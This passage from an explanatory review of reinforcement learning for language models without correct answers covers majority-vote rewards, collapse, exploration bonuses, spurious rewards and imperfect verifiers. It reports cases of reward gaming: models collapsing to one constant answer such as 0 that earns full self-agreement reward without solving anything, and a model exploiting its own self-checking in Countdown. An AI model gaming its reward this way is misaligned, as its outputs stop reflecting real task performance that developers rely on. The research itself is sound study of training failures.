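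Voting can also make a model worse. Liao and colleagues tried TTRL with another small model on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Accuracy fell from 52.1% to 48.6%.

### Gains followed by collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on three sets of problems and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. Two of the training sets were MATH, with 12,000 problems, and past AIME competitions, with 919. With either training set, Self-Rewarded Training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy without access to the correct answers, matching the best results of reinforcement learning with gold labels.

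The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems and is harder. At first accuracy rose about as fast as with gold labels, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy that training with gold labels eventually reached, and then fell steeply. Training on MATH also collapsed when it continued for more than two passes through the data. The collapse coincided with a sudden jump in the reward for matching the majority answer.

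He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with a smaller model and five rewards, none of which required knowing the correct answer. One was the majority vote, and the other four rewarded confidence in various ways. They tuned the settings separately for each reward.

| Reward | What happened as training continued |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority answer | Slow decline |
| How far each word's probabilities are from uniform | Slow decline |
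| Probability of the whole solution | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability of the words | Repetitive text |
| Low average entropy | Repetitive text |

The third row reflects the advantage short texts have in total probability. Averaging over the words removes that advantage, but a model can then raise its average by repeating predictable words. The majority vote avoids both problems because it ignores everything except the final answer, but it only delayed the collapse. Even with the most stable settings found, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through DAPO.

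To see how training changes a model's answers to individual questions, He and colleagues trained the same small model on 25 problems from MATH-500, one at a time, for 100 passes each. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident in its original answer without changing whether that answer was right. In the other three, two wrong answers became correct and one correct answer became wrong. The experiment used the average log-probability reward, so it is only indirect evidence about voting, but their theory predicts this pattern for both rewards.

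How long a model can train before it fails depends heavily on the starting model. Seven models trained with the majority-vote reward under deliberately aggressive settings took between 14 and 195 steps before less than 1% of their rewards were accurate. The models that lasted longest also tended to gain most from ordinary reinforcement learning with gold labels. He and colleagues therefore suggest running the method until it fails as a low-compute test of which model is worth training properly.

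### Popular errors and empty answers

He and colleagues attribute the collapse to questions on which a model's confidence doesn't match its correctness. But their theorem can't explain a drop this large. If the model kept its first majority answer to every question, accuracy would level off near the share of questions where that answer was right. Accuracy can approach zero only if the model abandons correct majority answers.

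In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a general model with 3 billion parameters on science problems, rewarding agreement with the majority of 16 samples. Its accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. In a problem about preparing a sugar solution of a given concentration, the model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. In another, about the maximum speed of a wheel slowed by friction, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. All of its samples agreed on 0, so they all received the full reward. Rahman and colleagues give only these two examples and don't report how many questions got the same answer, but they describe the model as converging toward a single output.

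Shafayat and colleagues saw a more extreme version, in which the collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer for almost any question. They point out that this is an optimal solution to the training objective. A model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself, without needing to solve any of the questions.

The answer 0 was surely not the model's most common answer about sucrose at the start. This failure is therefore different from the one in the running example, where A wins because it was already the most common answer to that question. A constant answer like 0 spreads because it earns the reward on every question. The theorem can't predict this because it treats each question separately, while in a real model all questions share the same parameters, and a habit learned on one can carry over to the rest.

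In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) had a small model answer 64 multiple-choice questions, each with ten letters to choose from, and rewarded it for agreement among its samples. The model ended up giving the same letter for most of the questions, although the questions were unrelated.

The two failures also damage a model differently. In the science example, the correct result still appeared in the reasoning, and only the last line was useless. A person would notice the problem immediately. When A wins in the running example, the solutions that lead to B disappear, and the model may be left with a fluent, consistent argument for A.

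Collapse into a constant answer is mostly a danger with large training sets. In 600-step runs on random subsets of DAPO, He and colleagues found that training collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. The results for 32 and 512 problems were the same with all three random seeds. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that with few questions, a model soon reaches full agreement on each one separately, after which the rewards no longer change it. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the model still disagrees with itself, and any shortcut to agreement earns a reward on them. When they trained a model on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, its repeated attempts at nearly every question also came to agree, but the answers differed between questions and accuracy stayed high.

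Small sets therefore protect against constant answers, but they do nothing for a question whose majority answer is wrong.

### Stopping early, fixing the labels and choosing easier questions

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at almost the same step on all their tests, so a small set of problems with known answers is enough to choose the stopping point. They used 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems, so this method needs far fewer known answers than ordinary training.

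They also tried taking the vote only once, with the original model, and then rewarding agreement with the stored majority answers. Giving the same answer to every problem now earns little reward because it matches few of the stored answers. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as before. However, the method still rewards the original model's popular errors, because the stored answers include every wrong majority.

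Fixed labels can't prevent all damage either. In a deliberately extreme test, He et al. sampled solutions to 1,024 problems once, computed the rewards from that first vote, and updated the model 1,024 times on the same samples. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, and accuracy on all three test sets fell to zero.

Another option is to train only on questions where the vote is likely to be right. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO on which the original model's answers agreed most, a selection that needs no gold labels. Training on these questions didn't collapse in three passes through the data, and accuracy came close to that of training on all of DAPO with gold labels. This is encouraging for building a better mathematics model, but less useful for finding the answers to the other two thirds of the questions.

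### Keeping minority answers alive

Some methods try to keep any one answer from taking over completely, for example by adding a reward for variety. Researchers call this exploration and usually set its strength by trial and error. Hwang and Hwang calculate how strong it has to be.

Their simplest model has $n$ possible answers to one question. An answer's reward is its own current share, which is the chance that another sample agrees with it. A second term, of strength $c$, pulls every answer toward an equal share of $1/n$. The outcome depends on two thresholds:

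$$c_{\text{low}} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad c_{\text{high}} = \frac{n}{4(n-1)}$$

Below the lower threshold, the answer that starts with the largest share almost always dominates. Above the upper threshold, all answers end up equally common. Between the two, the result depends on the starting shares, and if one answer already has a large lead, it takes more exploration to keep it from dominating.

The running example has three answers, so the thresholds are 0.333 and 0.375. With $c=0.3$, A settles at about 72%, and B and C at 14% each, so ten samples would still include B 77% of the time. With $c=0.4$, all three settle at 33%. B does not become the most common answer in either case. Exploration even erases B's lead over C, because it pulls the answers toward equal shares regardless of which is better.

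Hwang and Hwang prove that this limitation is general. For B to overtake A, the two would first have to become equally common. Any rule that treats all answers alike would then change both by the same amount, so they would stay equal. Exploration of this kind can preserve a correct minority answer but can't make it the majority answer. The proof covers the average effect of training on a single question. In practice, training on other questions can change the order, as can chance when each vote counts only a few answers.

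TTRL's all-or-nothing reward needs much stronger exploration than the smoother reward in this model. With ten possible answers and 16 samples per vote, the two thresholds are 0.363 and 0.766 for TTRL's reward, compared with 0.088 and 0.243 for the smoother one. A setting that works for one method may therefore have no effect in another. Raising the sampling temperature changes how fast a model collapses but not whether it does.

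### A bonus for rare answers

A more practical form of exploration adds a bonus to the reward of uncommon answers. If $N_a$ of the $G$ samples give answer $a$, Hwang and Hwang set the bonus at $-c\log(N_a/G)$. Suppose the model has almost collapsed, so that $G-1$ samples agree and only one differs. The majority answer gets a reward of 1 plus a very small bonus, while the other answer gets only its bonus of $c\log G$. The difference between the rare answer's total and the majority's is

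$$c\log(G-1) - 1$$

The rare answer therefore becomes more likely only if $c$ is above $1/\log(G-1)$, which is 0.51 for groups of 8 and 0.24 for groups of 64.

This holds if the bonus is added before GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation. When seven of eight samples agree, the standard deviation of the vote rewards is 0.33, so dividing by it triples the majority's advantage. Hwang and Hwang calculate that a bonus added after the division must be about two to three times as strong to overcome this larger advantage. The difference is easy to miss when copying a setting from one program to another.

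They tested this with a small mathematics model on 128 problems from MATH-500, chosen so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed if one answer made up at least 95% of the samples that gave an answer, and they left out problems that were already close to this at the start. After 200 steps of TTRL without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the remaining problems had collapsed. A bonus with $c=0.6$, slightly above the predicted threshold, reduced this to between 0% and 2% when they added it before the division. Adding the same bonus after the division had no visible effect, with 62% to 77% collapsed.

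The surviving answers included many correct ones. With the early bonus, at least one of 32 samples was correct on 71.0% of problems, compared with 56.1% after plain TTRL. But single answers were correct only 36.5% of the time, barely above the untrained model's 35.4%. Plain TTRL reached 48.1%, about what one would expect if the model had settled on its first majority answer to each question and half of those were right.

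A developer needs some way to recognise the extra correct answers in order to use them. Hwang and Hwang had a separate model, trained to score mathematical reasoning, choose the best of 32 samples. Its choices were correct 60.3% of the time with samples from the untrained model, 52.6% after plain TTRL, and 56.9% after TTRL with the bonus. The bonus reduced the damage from training on majority votes, but this kind of selection still worked better with the untrained model.

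The test covers one small model and a set of problems where the majority answer is wrong unusually often. On easier problems, plain TTRL would raise the accuracy of single answers more, and there would be fewer correct minority answers to protect.

### Rephrased questions and weak majorities

Other remedies change which answers earn a reward. Co-Reward, which He and colleagues include in their overview of such methods, also asks the model a reworded version of the question and takes a second vote. An answer gets one point for matching the majority on the original wording and another for matching the majority on the new wording.

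This can help when the majority answer depends on the wording. If B wins the vote on a rephrased version of the example question, A and B each earn one point and C earns none. An idealised update with $\beta=1$ raises A from 50% to 57% and B from 30% to 34%, while C falls from 20% to 8%. A still leads, but B's share now grows instead of shrinking. If A wins both votes, it earns two points and its share grows faster than before. This is the likely result with a real misconception, because a model that has wrongly learned that Python rounds halves away from zero will probably give that answer however one phrases the question.

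*RESTRAIN* showed that answers with few votes are less likely to be correct, and its training method uses this fact. The method gives some credit to less common answers as well as the most common one, so some minority answers are kept when the vote is close. It gives less weight to questions with inconsistent answers. When even the leading answer has too few votes, it penalises all the samples, which avoids training on the least reliable majorities and pushes the model to look for a different answer.

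A wrong answer can still win strong agreement. For one experiment, He and colleagues searched DAPO for problems on which a small model's most common answer was wrong but had more than 40% of 64 votes, and they easily found 32 to train on. A penalty for weak agreement would miss many such questions unless its threshold were high, and a high threshold would also penalise correct answers the model is still unsure of.

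## Why training on wrong answers can still raise accuracy

After majority-vote training, a model's single answers are sometimes more accurate than the vote it learned from, which shouldn't happen if training only made each question's majority answer more likely. Before TTRL, a vote among 64 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, got 66.4% of MATH-500 right. After TTRL, the vote got 85.2% right, and single answers were right more often than the original vote. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that this is puzzling only if we consider one question at a time. The model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one can improve its answers to others, even when the training rewarded a wrong answer.

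### Training on one question, improving on another

He et al. showed this on a very small scale. They chose six MATH-500 problems on which a small model's most confident solution was usually wrong, and trained a separate copy of the model on each problem for 100 passes. The reward was the average log-probability of the words in a solution, not a majority vote. The copies became more confident in their wrong answers, but they went from wrong to right on two problems they hadn't been trained on.

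The choice of those two problems makes the result less surprising. They were the two that had changed from wrong to right when He and colleagues trained on 25 problems one at a time. The model's most confident solutions to them were already mostly correct, so anything that made it produce its most confident solution more often would have helped.

A second test used the 32 DAPO problems for which a strong majority of the model's answers agreed on a wrong answer. After 100 steps of majority-vote training, the majority answers to these problems were still wrong, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC had risen. If the running example had been one of the 32, the model would have stopped giving B, the correct answer, while getting better at other questions.

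### Adding up a batch

In each training step, GRPO works on a batch of questions, often several hundred. For every response $y_{ij}$ to a question $x_i$, the program computes a gradient, a list of numbers that specifies how to change each parameter to make that response more probable. It multiplies this by the response's GRPO score $A_{ij}$ and adds everything up:

$$G = \sum_i g_i, \qquad g_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\nabla \log \pi(y_{ij}\mid x_i)$$

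The program then changes the parameters in the direction $G$, a long sum to which each question contributes one term, $g_i$.

Wilson and colleagues measured how much of the change in a model's output on a question comes from that question's own term. In two Qwen3 models, with batches of 64 to 128 questions, the share was only 0.1% to 0.4%. Their measure grows with the square of the change (a step ten times as large gave a result about a hundred times as large), so as a share of the change's actual size, it is more like 3% to 6%. That is still small, but the share is larger in smaller batches. With eight questions, it was between 3% and 30% by their measure, depending on the model.

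The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base included 76 questions whose majority answer was wrong. The majority-vote update was estimated to make correct responses more likely on 82% of them. Nearly all of this improvement came from the other questions in the batch, and it was about as large as it would have been with gold labels.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

One wrong label does little harm, but a batch may contain a hundred of them, and the question is whether their effects add up. The majority-vote reward and the gold reward are identical on any question whose majority answer is right, so the two updates differ only because of questions with a wrong majority. Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into two parts:

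$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp$$

The shrinkage $\lambda$ is the fraction of the gold update that is missing, and the misdirection $E_\perp$ is the part at right angles to the gold update. Shrinkage makes the step smaller but keeps it in the right direction, while misdirection changes the direction.

Misdirection can be small because the pushes that questions have in common add up faster than the pushes specific to each question. Suppose each question pushes the parameters by 1 unit in its own direction and by 0.15 units in a direction common to all questions. With billions of parameters, unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so the total of the separate pushes grows only as the square root of the number of questions, while the total of the common pushes grows in proportion to that number. With 10 questions, the separate pushes total about 3.2 units and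 the common ones 1.5. With 100 questions the totals are 10 and 15, and with 10,000 they are 100 and 1,500.

In general, if $B$ pushes have a typical length $s$ and an average alignment $\rho$ (roughly the average cosine of the angle between two of them), the squared length of their sum is

$$B s^2\,\big(1 + (B-1)\rho\big)$$

The first term comes from the pushes themselves and the second from their overlap in pairs. Now let a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions have a wrong majority. Applying the rule to the errors (subscript $e$) and to the gold pushes (subscript $g$) gives the size $R$ of the misdirection relative to the gold update:

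$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

Suppose 40% of the majority answers are wrong, errors and gold pushes are equally long, and the gold pushes have an alignment of 0.02. The misdirection then depends on the batch size like this:

| Questions in the batch | Errors unrelated ($\rho_e = 0$) | Errors as aligned as the gold pushes ($\rho_e = 0.02$) |
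|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

A larger batch removes the effect of unrelated errors, however many there are, but it can't reduce the effect of shared errors below a floor, which is 0.40 here. The formula doesn't cover shrinkage, though, and if $\lambda$ came close to 1, little useful signal would remain.

### How well votes and gold labels agree

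To test this, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every response. They could then calculate the update that any reward would have produced from the same responses, and compare the directions of two updates by their cosine. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

Even two gold updates don't agree perfectly if they come from different questions, because much of each update is specific to the questions that produced it. The researchers therefore split the questions into halves and measured three cosines across the halves: majority vote with gold ($X$), gold with gold ($Y$) and majority vote with majority vote ($Z$). The ratio $X/\sqrt{YZ}$ estimates what the cosine between majority-vote and gold updates would be with unlimited questions.

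| Model | Gold with gold | Majority vote with gold | Estimate for unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

The estimates above 1 are due to sampling error. On average, majority votes push all five models in practically the same direction as gold labels do. The estimates for the Llama models are the least certain, with a 95% interval of 0.92 to 1.07 for the smaller one.

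The errors also look unrelated when measured directly. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the gold pushes from two questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.022 where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. For the errors, the averages were 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as for random rewards.

The clearest evidence comes from adding errors to the gold rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. If each 0 or 1 reward $r$ flips with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected reward is $(1-2\varepsilon)r + \varepsilon$. GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes the constant, so flipping 20% of the rewards at random should shorten the expected update to 60% of its length without changing its direction. The measured cosine between the updates with and without errors was 1.01. Wilson and colleagues then flipped 20% by a shared rule that took rewards from the longest correct responses and gave them to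 the shortest wrong ones. The cosine fell to 0.29, and with about 30% flipped it was −0.13. This rule favours short responses on every question, so its errors add up across questions.

Rewards for confidence have the same weakness to a lesser degree. After an adjustment for length, one such reward had a cosine similarity with gold of 0.94 to 0.97 on the Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 on the Llama models.

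The main comparison leaves out questions on which all 16 responses received the same gold reward, because gold labels then produce no update direction to compare with. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this removed 92 of 256 questions. On some of these, every response was wrong, but a majority vote could reward a wrong answer. Including the removed questions hardly changed the estimated cosine (0.985), but it raised the misdirection in the actual batch from 0.43 to 0.75 times the gold update. So questions far beyond a model's ability make each update noisier, even if the noise eventually averages out.

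### What happened in training

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same sequence of problems, once with gold labels and once with majority votes. They tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, almost none of which were in the training set. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of these. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, 13 of those 66 majorities (20%) had become correct, while only 3 of the 68 correct ones had become wrong. Chance would explain some of the corrections, since 7% of wrong majorities became right when the researchers compared two halves of the trained model's samples.

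The gain was much larger for single answers, whose accuracy on these problems doubled from 18.5% to 37.4%. Part of this gain may come from better formatting. In the run with gold labels, the share of responses with a readable final answer rose from 67% at the start to 84% by the eighth step. Learning to finish with a readable answer would help on every question, and majority voting rewards it as reliably as gold labels do, because a response without one gets no reward in either case.

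Training on gold labels still worked better. On all of MATH-500, it raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote from 74.7% to 84.5%, while majority-vote training raised it to 77.2%. Single-answer accuracy rose by 26.2 points with gold labels and 23.7 points with majority votes. Majority-vote training therefore achieved about 90% of the gold-label improvement in single answers but only a quarter of the improvement in the vote. Doubling the batch did not close the gap at step 10, so misdirection within single updates probably isn't the reason.

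One possible reason is that errors accumulate over time. The errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, which is small compared with 0.40 for the gold updates but clearly above 0.001 for random rewards. Over nine steps, the total error grew slightly faster than it would have by chance. Training repeatedly on the same question also keeps pushing the model toward the same wrong answer, as happened with the 32 DAPO problems.

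These runs used one model and lasted only 26 steps, while the collapses described in the previous section mostly came after hundreds of steps. Wilson and colleagues therefore explain the early rise in accuracy but not the later fall. One remedy for the fall is to store the original model's votes and keep using them. In these runs, stored votes delivered 63% of the gold update by step 20, compared with 98% for fresh votes, so storing votes may make training more stable partly by slowing it down.

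Longer training runs with random errors give mixed support. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of imperfect rewards. In one, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards of 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, although random errors at that rate should only have slowed its learning. Evidently, a model can fail to learn even when its updates point the right way on average.

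### Rewards that ignore the answer

If much of what a model gains comes from habits that help on many questions, even a reward that has nothing to do with correctness might bring them out. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that it can. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, with five different rewards:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
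|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 points |
| A wrong majority answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

For the third reward, the researchers kept only problems where the original model's majority answer was wrong, and rewarded the model for repeating that answer, which is A in the running example. They suggest that many wrong answers are close to the right one, so a rewarded solution is often mostly sound, and that the model must at least finish with a readable answer to earn the reward.

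Neither explanation works when rewards are random. Shao and colleagues point to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes a Python program and then makes up its output, without being able to run it. Before training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers. It was right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. The training raised the share of answers with code to about 95%. If all the answers that originally had no code had become as accurate as those with code, accuracy would have risen by about 11.5 points, or about half of the gain from random rewards. Starting the model's answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training.

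Random rewards should cancel out on average, so something else must favour the habit. Shao and colleagues trace it to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can change a word's probability, typically to 20% either way. Once the probability has risen past the upper limit, rewards can't raise it further but penalties can still lower it, and the reverse is true below the lower limit. A word that starts at 50% can pass either limit, but one that starts at 85% can't pass its upper limit, which would be 102%, so clipping can only favour raising its probability.

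Words that are already very likely therefore become more likely, whether or not they lead to correct answers. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer raised accuracy consistently, and it rose or fell by chance from run to run. Clipping thus sharpened the model without a vote or a filter, which happened to help because Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a useful habit.

### Differences between model families

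Llama and OLMo models tend to answer differently, and spurious rewards mostly failed to improve them and sometimes made them worse. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its answers, but it was right only 21% of the time with code and 40% without. Its accuracy fell when Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong majority answers or correct formatting alone. When they gave the same rewards only to responses without Python, accuracy rose by 5.5 and 8.9 points, respectively.

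Rahman and colleagues found a similar divide with majority-vote rewards, which in their experiments brought lasting gains only to models specialised in mathematics. The difference seems to come from what a model has already learned. They trained a small Llama model further on 52 billion tokens of mathematics, then trained it to imitate worked-out reasoning. The model then improved markedly with majority-vote rewards, and also when 70% of the labels were wrong. Imitating final solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect.

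The Llama results can be consistent with the close agreement between votes and gold labels that Wilson and colleagues measured, because sometimes neither improves these models much. Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote method raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 from 52.7% to about 58.5%, and gold labels raised it only to 59.0%.

### Did the models remember the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed another explanation, that Qwen models had seen the test problems during pretraining. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%, often without having seen what the problem asked. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

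Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards brought no reliable gain, and rewarding only incorrect answers quickly ruined its performance. They concluded that spurious rewards had merely helped the model retrieve memorised answers.

The evidence of memorisation is strong, but the arithmetic experiment does not isolate its effect. The new problems were also a different kind of task, with long decimal answers and a reward for coming close. Wu and colleagues note that in the ten-step problems, the model typically gave its chosen words a probability of around 50%, a level at which clipping has little effect. If that explains the result, random rewards would have failed on these problems even if memorisation played no part in the earlier results.

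The two explanations also overlap, since a model is already very likely to write an answer it has memorised. Shao and colleagues' results fit both. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, the rewards other than gold changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, far less than on MATH-500.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues against contamination on the grounds that its training data isn't among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. Such lists may be incomplete, and the larger concern is that the test problems may have been in Qwen's training data. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) offers better evidence that the effect isn't due only to Qwen's memory or use of code. Spurious rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic task, although that model almost never wrote code. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two starting models changed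 by different amounts after training on identical responses with identical random rewards, which again suggests that the starting model is decisive.

Some of the gains may also come from measuring the starting model inaccurately. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several such papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's original accuracy was much higher without its standard chat formatting, so part of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to that formatting.

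By February 2026, Shao and colleagues stated in their revised abstract that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". This matters for Wilson and colleagues' training runs because they used a Qwen3 model, and Wu and colleagues found similar memorisation in that series. Some of the 13 repaired majorities may be answers the model had already seen. The overlap check covered only the reinforcement learning problems, not the pretraining text.

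### Misconceptions shared by many questions

Errors that differ from question to question largely cancel in a large batch, but errors that come from one misconception would reinforce one another. If a model wrongly believes that Python rounds halves away from zero, every question that depends on the rule pushes the model in a similar direction. Krestnikov's experiments suggest that pretraining does little to filter out false rules like this one.

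The formula for misdirection shows how few questions this might take. With the other assumptions unchanged, if only 5% of the questions have a wrong majority but all of their errors point in exactly the same direction ($\rho_e = 1$), the misdirection in a batch of 1,000 is 0.35 times the gold update, compared with 0.14 when 40% of the questions have unrelated errors. This is an extreme case, since real errors would not line up perfectly. But because misdirection is at right angles to the gold update, the model could keep improving on average while the misconception grew stronger, and an overall test score might not reveal it.

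Wilson and colleagues predict that majority votes will fall furthest behind gold labels in subjects with widely shared misconceptions, but they did not test this, and apparently nobody else has tested it directly. Their length rule is a shared error, but it concerns style rather than belief, as does the error in an experiment by Egashira and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe. When a faulty checker in that experiment rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the fault.

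Other studies used wrong answers that the model itself tended to give, which differed from question to question. Rahman and colleagues replaced correct labels with the model's most frequent wrong answers. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels replaced, while Llama models got worse results once 50% were replaced. Zhu and colleagues, whose study is also covered in Gupta and Joshi's survey, replaced every label this way. The score on MATH-500 fell by 9 points, although 16.4% of the labels meant to be wrong were correct.

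A direct test would start with a model that applies one false rule to many questions, such as a wrong way of rounding halves. Researchers would train it on its own majority-vote answers to a mix of those questions and ordinary ones, varying the proportions. They would then check whether the model applied the false rule more often to new questions while its overall accuracy rose.

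## Checking answers against something outside the model

A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of a model's samples share, because the samples are its only evidence. A verifier adds evidence from elsewhere. In the running example, suppose a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 for B, the true answer, and 0 for A and C. The reinforcement learning formula is the same as for majority votes. With $\beta=1$, each idealised update still multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by about 2.72, but the rewarded answer is now B:

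| Updates | A | B (true) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 54% | 13% |
| 2 | 17% | 76% | 7% |
| 3 | 7% | 90% | 3% |

B overtakes A after one update, although A started well ahead. An answer's initial popularity affects only how long this takes. If B had started at 1%, it would have taken seven updates to pass 90%.

Because the formula multiplies odds, a share of zero stays at zero. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a more detailed model of GRPO. In practice, B's share can fail to grow even when it is above zero, because B may be missing from the samples. If a model gives B once in 1,000 tries and draws eight samples per question, B appears in fewer than 1% of the groups. In the other groups, every answer earns 0, so training on them changes nothing.

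### How accurate a verifier has to be

Real verifiers make mistakes in both directions. Let $t$ be the chance that a verifier passes a correct answer and $f$ the chance that it passes a wrong one. Rad and colleagues show that the direction of learning depends only on the difference

$$J = t - f$$

If $J$ is positive, correct answers take over, and if it is negative, wrong answers do. If it is zero, their shares drift at random. GRPO cancels out any reward that right and wrong answers receive equally.

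If the errors average out over many samples, each idealised update multiplies B's odds by $e^{J/\beta}$. A verifier that passes 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.4, so it needs seven or eight updates to change the odds as much as a perfect verifier does in three. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate", meaning that such errors slow the change but don't alter the eventual result.

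In their experiments, which added artificial errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python, the model switched from learning to unlearning near $J=0$, as predicted. But real training stops at some point, so slower learning produces a worse model. Gupta and Joshi report that, at $J=0.3$, the model in this study reached a final score of 16.0 when most errors were wrongly rejected programs and 14.6 when most were wrongly accepted ones, compared with 20.8 without errors.

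*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that training could tolerate more verifier error. When the verifier made both kinds of error 5% of the time, the best score on unit tests was 0.89. The best score fell to 0.87 with error rates of 30%, 0.85 with 40% and 0.78 with 50%, where the reward is no better than a coin toss. Most of these figures come from a single run, and the score of 0.78 suggests that the model could already do much of the task before this training.

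Random errors do less harm than systematic ones. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, language models acted as judges. Judges that were at most 81% accurate made the trained model worse than it was at the start, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If half of the answers are correct, a judge that is right 81% of the time has a $J$ of about 0.6, so random errors at that rate should only have slowed learning. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a verifier is good enough.

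### Weighting votes by running code

Liao and colleagues use their Python check to weight the votes. If the program translated from a solution produces the same answer as the solution, the solution counts as verified and gets five votes instead of one. Training then rewards the answer with the most votes. For the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model described earlier, accuracy after training was:

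| Test | Plain majority vote | Vote weighted by code |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| AMC | 48.9% | 50.9% |
| MATH-500 | 73.0% | 74.6% |
| MATH-500, easiest level | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| Second level | 88.0% | 88.2% |
| Third level | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| Fourth level | 69.7% | 72.0% |
| Hardest level | 47.0% | 49.0% |

On MATH-500, weighting the votes added almost nothing on the two easiest levels and about two points on each of the others. The gain on AIME was five points, but that test has only 30 questions, so the gain amounts to one and a half questions. The better evidence is that the weighted vote won all 15 comparisons across five models and three tests.

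Only a quarter of the solutions that this verifier approved were correct, but it still helped because correct solutions were even rarer among all those it checked. The published figures imply that about 13% of all the solutions were correct, and that the verifier approved 52% of these and 24% of the wrong ones, so its $J$ was about 0.28.

A verifier this weak can only overturn close votes. Suppose it passes half of the correct solutions and a quarter of the wrong ones, and a model answers the example question 100 times. If each verified solution gets five votes and each unverified one gets one, A gets 100 votes, B gets 90 and C gets 40, so A still wins. If each verified solution gets ten votes instead, B wins by 165 to 162.5. In the experiments, verification changed the winner on 5% of AIME questions, 11% of AMC questions and 13% of MATH-500 questions. Giving unverified solutions one vote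 each worked better than ignoring them, perhaps because translation errors cluster on particular questions.

Part of the benefit came from having a second model check the solutions. On AIME, a checking model that could not run code raised accuracy from 15.8% to 18.3%, and running the code raised it to 20.8%. The gain was much larger on knights-and-knaves logic puzzles, where plain majority voting had made the model worse. Having a logic solver check the translated solutions raised accuracy there from 52.1% to 78.5%.

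### A model that checks its own work

In the puzzle game Countdown, players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Solutions can be hard to find but are easy to check. He and colleagues had two small models judge their own solutions and used the verdicts as rewards. This made both models much more accurate than rewarding confidence did. Around step 200, the verdicts became less reliable as the model began to exploit its own checking, but they later recovered, and true accuracy rose throughout.

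The method depended on how well the model followed instructions. A version trained to follow them improved from just over 60% accuracy to over 80%. It worked with both wordings of the checking prompt that He and colleagues tried, while the version without this training worked with only one.

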